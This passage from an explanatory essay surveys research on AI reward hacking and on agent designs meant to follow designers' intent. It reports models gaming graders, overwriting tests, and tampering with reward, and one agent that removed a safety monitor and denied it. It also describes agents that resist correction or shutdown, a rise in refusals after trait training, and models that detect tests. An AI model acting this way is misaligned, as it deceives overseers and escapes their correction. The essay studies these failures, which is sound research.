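This training raised the average grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b was more prone to reward hacking, which is mild evidence that the method measures something real.

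The documents never mentioned editing test files, and Redwood Research's training did not involve pleasing a grader through programming style. Højmark and colleagues therefore conclude that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders as well as particular tricks. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that sensitivity to graders is not confined to unfinished checkpoints, because OpenAI had already finished training and released that model.

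### Planted beliefs and suspicious models

The evidence that this sensitivity grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, and mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents might also have made one party more convincing than another, or changed the models in ways the team did not intend. If one party was more convincing, that could distort the size of a gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that learned from the same documents.

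The team had to adjust its documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the method may have failed, so a negative result such as vigji's with the open model Olmo 3 is hard to interpret.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But when they later trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The new belief had changed what the model said about cheating but had not replaced an older association between cheating and bad behavior.

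Invented documents worked better when they created an association that the model did not already have. A belief about whether a grader likes single quotation marks is such an association, so the objection is fairly weak against the results on programming style. It is stronger against the honesty experiment, because one copy of the model had to accept that OpenAI's leadership prefers finished tasks to honesty, which probably conflicts with much of its earlier training data.

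Models that recognize a test are a more serious problem for future work. Højmark and colleagues tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of using documents. The early and late o3 checkpoints both favored the grader, but the late one did not consistently do so more strongly. In some transcripts, models treated the stated preference as a trap. One decided to side with users because it expected the real graders to reward that.

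In one arrangement of the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. When the team added a one-line label that encourages models to consider whether they are being tested, the model went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. A more capable model might become suspicious of invented documents in the same way. The team used other models to search about 80,000 transcripts for such suspicion, though this could only detect doubts that a model had written down. They found one transcript in which a model suggested that the information about grading might be a red herring.

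### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat could also become malicious in ways unrelated to graders. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that this happened at Anthropic. Researchers taught models about ways to cheat, using either prompts or invented documents, and then trained them in some of Anthropic's real coding environments where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat, then also cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Some pretended to share their developers' aims.

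The wider misbehavior largely disappeared when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable. This suggests that the misbehavior came from cheating in ways the models thought people didn't want, rather than from cheating alone.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so cheating was usually the only way to pass. By the end of training, the models cheated almost every time, and their misalignment scores had risen. The scores stayed low when the prompt permitted cheating and when the researchers fixed the environment so that cheating no longer worked.

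The effect was less consistent when Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiments with several open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their average rate of misalignment across a set of tests stayed below 15%. Much of that misalignment came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. One small model made the false accusation in 71% of attempts, while other models rarely or never did.

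Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misalignment. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in a more varied set of environments and let the models discover the cheats. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. On the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, both models scored close to zero for misalignment, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one test that it had also failed before training.

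Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke the effect. Partway through training, they began telling the models never to reward hack under any circumstances because it would be terrible and evil. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, and the models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts. The models did not become more misaligned in other ways. The developers had stated their intention as plainly as they could, but this had little lasting effect while the reward favored cheating.

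It is unclear why the experiments produced different results. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models can become broadly misaligned, since both did when trained directly on examples of insecure code. Describing the cheats in advance may lead a model to represent reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, while a model that discovers many different cheats by itself might learn only a collection of tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

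The AI Bach imagined takes the easy route to reward because it doesn't care about the task. It needn't be malicious. The models Yudelson and Ivanov studied resemble that AI more closely than the models that sabotaged safety research do.

### From pleasing a grader to controlling it

Some of the cheating in these experiments was reward tampering, unlike choosing a grader's favorite quotation marks. Yudelson and Ivanov describe gpt-oss-120b thinking about how to solve a problem, sometimes trying honestly and failing, and then remarking that it could cheat. It often overwrote the tests or the data they used. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The tests determined its reward, so it had altered its reward function because doing so was easier than the task, much as Bach predicted.

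However, the training had rewarded such tricks many times, and the models were less resourceful in unfamiliar settings. In a maze task, the reward function had a flaw that the models could have found by searching the files. They exploited it the few times they found it, but usually they didn't look. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, but not a general drive for reward. A capable reward maximiser would have kept searching as long as it expected searching to increase its reward.

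This seems to conflict with Højmark and colleagues' conclusion that reward hackers built on the same two open models had a broad tendency to satisfy graders. But both conclusions could be right, because using the quotation marks a grader rewards takes almost no effort, whereas searching an unfamiliar system takes many steps and may turn up nothing. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight penalty for length during training may have discouraged their models from exploring. A superintelligent AI might not avoid effort in this way, and would probably be better at finding flaws.

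The experiments also don't show whether an agent that controlled its reward would be harmless. The models worked on separate tasks, and none had the chance to secure its reward permanently or stop people from repairing the tests. A model that cheats on one programming problem and then stops may have stopped only because the task was over.

The grader gap also cannot distinguish Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seeker from their schemer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking a grader's approval as an end in itself acts the same under supervision as one seeking it only as a means, for instance to keep its developers from modifying it.

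## Agents built to look for the intended goal

Defenders of the Lebowski theorem hold that an agent has no motive to follow its designers' intention unless its objective refers to that intention. Several researchers have tried to build agents with such an objective, so that pursuing it includes finding out what the designers meant.

### Value learning

Daniel Dewey proposed a design of this kind in 2011 and called it value learning. The agent starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and it revises the probabilities as it observes the world. It scores an action by averaging over the candidates:

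value of a = the sum, over all s and u, of B(s | a) × P(u | observations) × u(s).

B(s | a) is again the probability of reaching state s by action a. P(u | observations) is the probability that u is the true utility function, the one the agent is supposed to maximize. The designer has to supply the rule that turns observations into these probabilities, and Everitt and Hutter found the early proposals for this rule speculative or vague.

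Their own version uses reward as the observation. In their chess example, the judge's reward equals the true utility of the position, though a rigged sensor can replace that reward. When the agent receives reward r in state s, it discards every candidate utility function that gives s a different value and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

One might expect an agent that wants to learn what people value to protect its evidence, but this one doesn't. Suppose it can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and has two candidates:

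| Candidate | Probability | Utility of the neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent considers losing on purpose and rigging its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then be in a lost position with a reward of 1, which fits only the second candidate. It predicts it will become certain that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses and rigs the sensor.

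Whatever reward the agent receives, all the remaining candidates assign that value to the state, so their average equals the reward. The agent's formula therefore reduces to the reward maximiser's.

### A limit on what the agent may do

Everitt and Hutter propose restricting the agent's actions by comparing two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s, given the condition of its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that s is really worth r, which is the total probability of the candidates that give s that value. The two should agree if nobody has tampered with the sensors. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities agree for every possible reward in every state the action might lead to.

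In the lost position with the rigged sensor, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the position is worth 1, so the rule forbids that plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

When the two predictions agree, the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs in any particular direction. If C(u) is the present probability of a candidate and C(u | s, r) its probability after the reward arrives, then

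the sum, over all r, of B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u).

Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look tells you nothing about whether there is milk inside, though seeing milk does. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door. Their theorem follows by substituting the equation into the agent's value formula:

value of a = the sum, over all s and u, of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

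The reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by rigging its sensor. It still learns from the reward it actually receives.

An agent that maximized this last formula directly would never learn if its probabilities stayed fixed. If they changed after each reward, its goal would change at each step. It would then have a reason to avoid learning, so that its later actions would serve its present goal, and it might even remove its own ability to learn. The constrained agent avoids this because it plans with the beliefs it will have after the reward arrives.

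Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward of −3, or stuck at the highest reward of 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. In most versions of the experiment, the rule allowed the constrained agent to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

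The designer must supply a set of candidate goals and starting probabilities that match the agent's predictions of reward whenever the sensors are accurate. This doesn't require listing every form of tampering or reading the agent's internal model of the world. In the toy world, Everitt and Hutter worked out the goals and probabilities from the agent's predictions in two states they knew to be free of tampering. They left open how to do this for a realistic agent, and how much an approximate match would weaken the result.

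The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. Some candidate utility functions could cause trouble too, by placing value on a rigged sensor. Cohen and colleagues' example of a box and a camera shows why accurate rewards alone wouldn't eliminate such a candidate.

Even if all of this worked, the agent would learn only what the judge rewards. If the judge of the online chess games counts a broken connection as a win, the agent will conclude that people value broken connections.

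### Treating the written rule as a clue

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses that mistake. The agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they want. It assumes that they chose a function that would lead to good behavior in the situations they had in mind, and that the function is a much weaker guide elsewhere. For example, if designers write a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, that reward is poor evidence of what they think about lava, so a cautious robot will go around any lava it comes across.

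Suppose the online chess machine is built this way and starts with three equally likely aims its designers might have: games won by playing chess, any game that meets the written definition, or long games whatever the result. The designers wrote the definition for a setting in which players sometimes disconnected but the machine could not make them do so. In that setting, the definition serves the first two aims equally well, and nobody who wanted long games would have written it. The machine therefore rules out the third aim and gives the other two a probability of one half each.

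Now it discovers that it can knock opponents offline. Let a win be worth 1, and suppose that designers who want real chess would value an attack on an opponent's connection at −2.

| Action | Value if they want real chess | Value if any listed win will do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play honestly, winning 70% of games | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Disconnect the opponent | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

A utility agent that takes the definition literally compares 0.7 with 1 and disconnects its opponent. The machine that treats the definition as a clue plays chess, and would disconnect its opponent only if it were more than 90% sure that its designers wouldn't mind.

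The result depends on the −2 given to a disconnection. If the machine thought its designers would give it a value of 0 instead, the average would be 0.5 and the machine would need to be only 70% sure. The machine must also have thought of the right intention. If it had not considered "games won by playing chess" as a candidate, caution about the written definition would not lead it to that intention.

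### Asking

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had already described a more general arrangement, now called an assistance game. A person and a machine act together, and the person's preferences, which only the person knows, determine the score for both. The machine therefore has a reason to watch what the person does, ask questions and accept correction.

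In the chess example, suppose that asking the designers costs the machine 0.05. It will disconnect opponents if they approve, and play honestly if they don't. With p as the probability that any listed win will do,

value of asking = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7 − 0.05.

At p = 0.5 this is 0.8, better than playing without asking. The theorem's defenders thought designers should be able to get similar behavior by telling a machine to ask when in doubt. Here the machine asks because the answer could improve its choice, so it doesn't need a separate instruction.

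Everitt and colleagues analyze agents of this type as "direct learning" agents. They show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only incentive to influence the information it receives from people is to make that information reveal more about what they want. This removes the incentive to fake approval, but the agent might still forcefully interrogate someone to learn their preferences sooner.

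### The agent that no longer needs to ask

The machine in the example asks only when p is between about 17% and 98%. When p is lower, it plays honestly without asking, and when p is higher, it disconnects its opponents without asking. Critics of assistance games object more generally that once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from their orders. If it is confident that people would be better off with it running, the critics argue, it has a reason to keep running when they try to switch it off.

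The usual reply is that this machine defers less because it has less to learn. If its beliefs about people's preferences are right, it will do what they want, including switching off when they really want it to. The designers need to keep it from becoming certain too soon, and they can help by giving some initial probability to every preference people might have.

The reply depends on the machine interpreting the evidence correctly. Suppose an earlier version of the chess machine disconnected its opponent in six games, and the designers didn't complain because they never read the records. The current machine reads the records and finds no complaints, but doesn't know why. It assumes that designers who minded would have complained about half of such games, so each game without a complaint halves the odds that they mind. After six games, it calculates a 98.5% probability that they don't mind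 and stops asking.

The error in this example is in the rule that connects what people do to what they want, not in the starting probabilities, which were unbiased. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from data within such a model, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to provide the rule. One common rule assumes that people usually pick the better option and are less likely to make a mistake the worse the consequences would be for them. That might describe ordinary behavior reasonably well, but not the behavior of someone the agent has manipulated.

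So the objection shows that an agent can stop accepting correction when people most need it to, which is when the agent is confident and wrong. As Everitt and colleagues put it, a direct learning agent will not learn from a correction it judges uninformative. The objection doesn't show that a correct and fully informed agent would do harm.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Even an agent with no model of what people want can lack a reason to rewrite its reward function if it scores possible futures with its current function. If the function is changed in one of those futures to return a higher number, that doesn't raise the future's score. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates changes to itself this way.

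Everitt and colleagues compare such agents with others in a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds, where

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want only diamonds, which means D = 1 and R = −1. But the agent starts with the values reversed, so it gets reward for rocks. It can step on special tiles to switch either value between 1 and −1, and visiting the user's tile sets both correctly.

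| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by the present function, and plans for later changes to it | Keeps away from the user and collects rocks |
| Judges by the present function, and ignores later changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user, so accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner that trusts the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

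The second agent doesn't want to set both values to 1, but it predicts that a corrected version of itself would start collecting diamonds. That would score badly under its current function, so it avoids the correction. Omohundro's chess robot resists learning checkers for the same reason.

The third agent plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, which may be false. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a correction to that function. The disadvantage is that it won't protect the function from accidents, since it plans as though they won't affect its later actions.

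Everitt and colleagues' result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

Even when that condition holds, the agent may have an incentive to deceive its reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world, would remove this incentive if the reward function could read those beliefs correctly. But further training can change how an agent represents its beliefs. Suppose one version of an agent stores "90% sure that the door is closed" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later version stores it as (0.1,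 0.9). A reward function that fitted the first version would encourage the second to do the opposite of what was intended.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fix a badly written reward function, such as the online chess machine's definition of a win.

One proposal that helps with the objection to assistance games is an agent that learns what people want but plans as though nobody will ever change the way it learns. The agent then has no reason to prevent such a change. If people see the learning go wrong, they can replace it with a fixed reward function, whether or not the agent agrees.

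### OpenAI's instructions to its models

Developers of language models describe the behavior they want in ordinary language and train models towards it, rather than writing down a list of candidate utility functions. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganized the Spec around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care.

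OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both. A new section of the Model Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people intend.

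OpenAI's Model Spec rejects purely literal obedience because it fails in cases people did not anticipate. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may suggest that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made.

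This resembles an assistance game because the model has to infer what people want and check when it is unsure. But the Spec also tells the model to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. A model that followed this instruction would defer even when it was confident, so it would keep deferring as it learned more. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an earlier explanation from OpenAI, gives a related reason for limiting its models' independence. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

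Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight and the discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. His main criticism is that several principles already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. When the literal instruction and the intention lead to the same action, an example can't teach a model which one to follow.

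Writing down how a model should behave also doesn't make it behave that way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Training on beneficial traits

OpenAI has also tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model such values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a language model to write realistic conversations, each designed to test one trait in one field. The 15 traits included truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and the 12 fields included health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

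They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received ordinary reinforcement learning throughout. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training data with the new conversations and rewarded the beneficial behavior.

| Test | Result of the trait training |
|---|---|
| New conversations about seven of the traits | Average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 |
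| 53 independent tests of safety, honesty and benefit to users | Better on 44, by an average of 9.1 points over all 53 |
| The same 53 tests, counting only statistically significant changes | Better on 30, worse on 3 |
| The 16 of those tests that used data from real users | Better on 14, by an average of 3.6 points over all 16 |

One example resembles the dispute over the intended goal. A user wanted to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and mentioned that the tests only required a high score. The ordinary model suggested returning a constant number so that the tests would pass, while the model with trait training explained how to build a better detector.

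Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose 5% came only from conversations about health. It did better on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, but it still cheated often.

The gains depended on what the model was rewarded for. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original rewards. So rewarding a model for doing what users ask was not enough to produce the broader change.

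Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. On the safety tests, the trained model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The trained model was also less affected by an instruction to behave badly. On five health and mental health tests, telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser.

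### Whether this is another proxy

The training rewarded responses that met written criteria. A reward-seeker that understood those criteria would score very well, so in that sense appearing faithful to the intended goal is another proxy for pursuing it.

A grader's approval may still be a much better proxy for the intended goal than passing tests. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem honestly 10% of the time, and a disguised cheat earns full reward unless the grader notices it. If honest failure earns nothing, cheating earns more on average whenever the grader misses more than 10% of cheats. If the grader instead gives half the reward to a model that reports it could not solve the problem, honesty earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so cheating earns more only if the grader misses more than 55% of cheats. This greatly reduces the incentive to cheat, but the incentive returns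 on any task where the grader can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. Such tasks will probably become more common as models' knowledge exceeds that of the people and programs that grade them.

The trait study contains some evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy the study's criteria. After training on health conversations, it cheated less at programming, which a model that had learned only to pass whatever tests it faced would not have done. However, a more sophisticated reward-seeker might have guessed that the researchers were looking for cheating. The gains on the 16 tests that used data from real users make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Those gains were smaller than the average over all the tests, but the 16 tests also measured different things from the others, so the difference doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the model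 suspecting that someone is testing it.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment with the supervisor shows why good scores aren't enough to establish that a model has its own reason to be honest. A researcher who saw the late o3 checkpoint only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have thought it fairly trustworthy. The same method could test a model with trait training. If the model kept its promise even when it believed the grader wanted the job done at any cost, that would be much better evidence that the training had given it such a reason.
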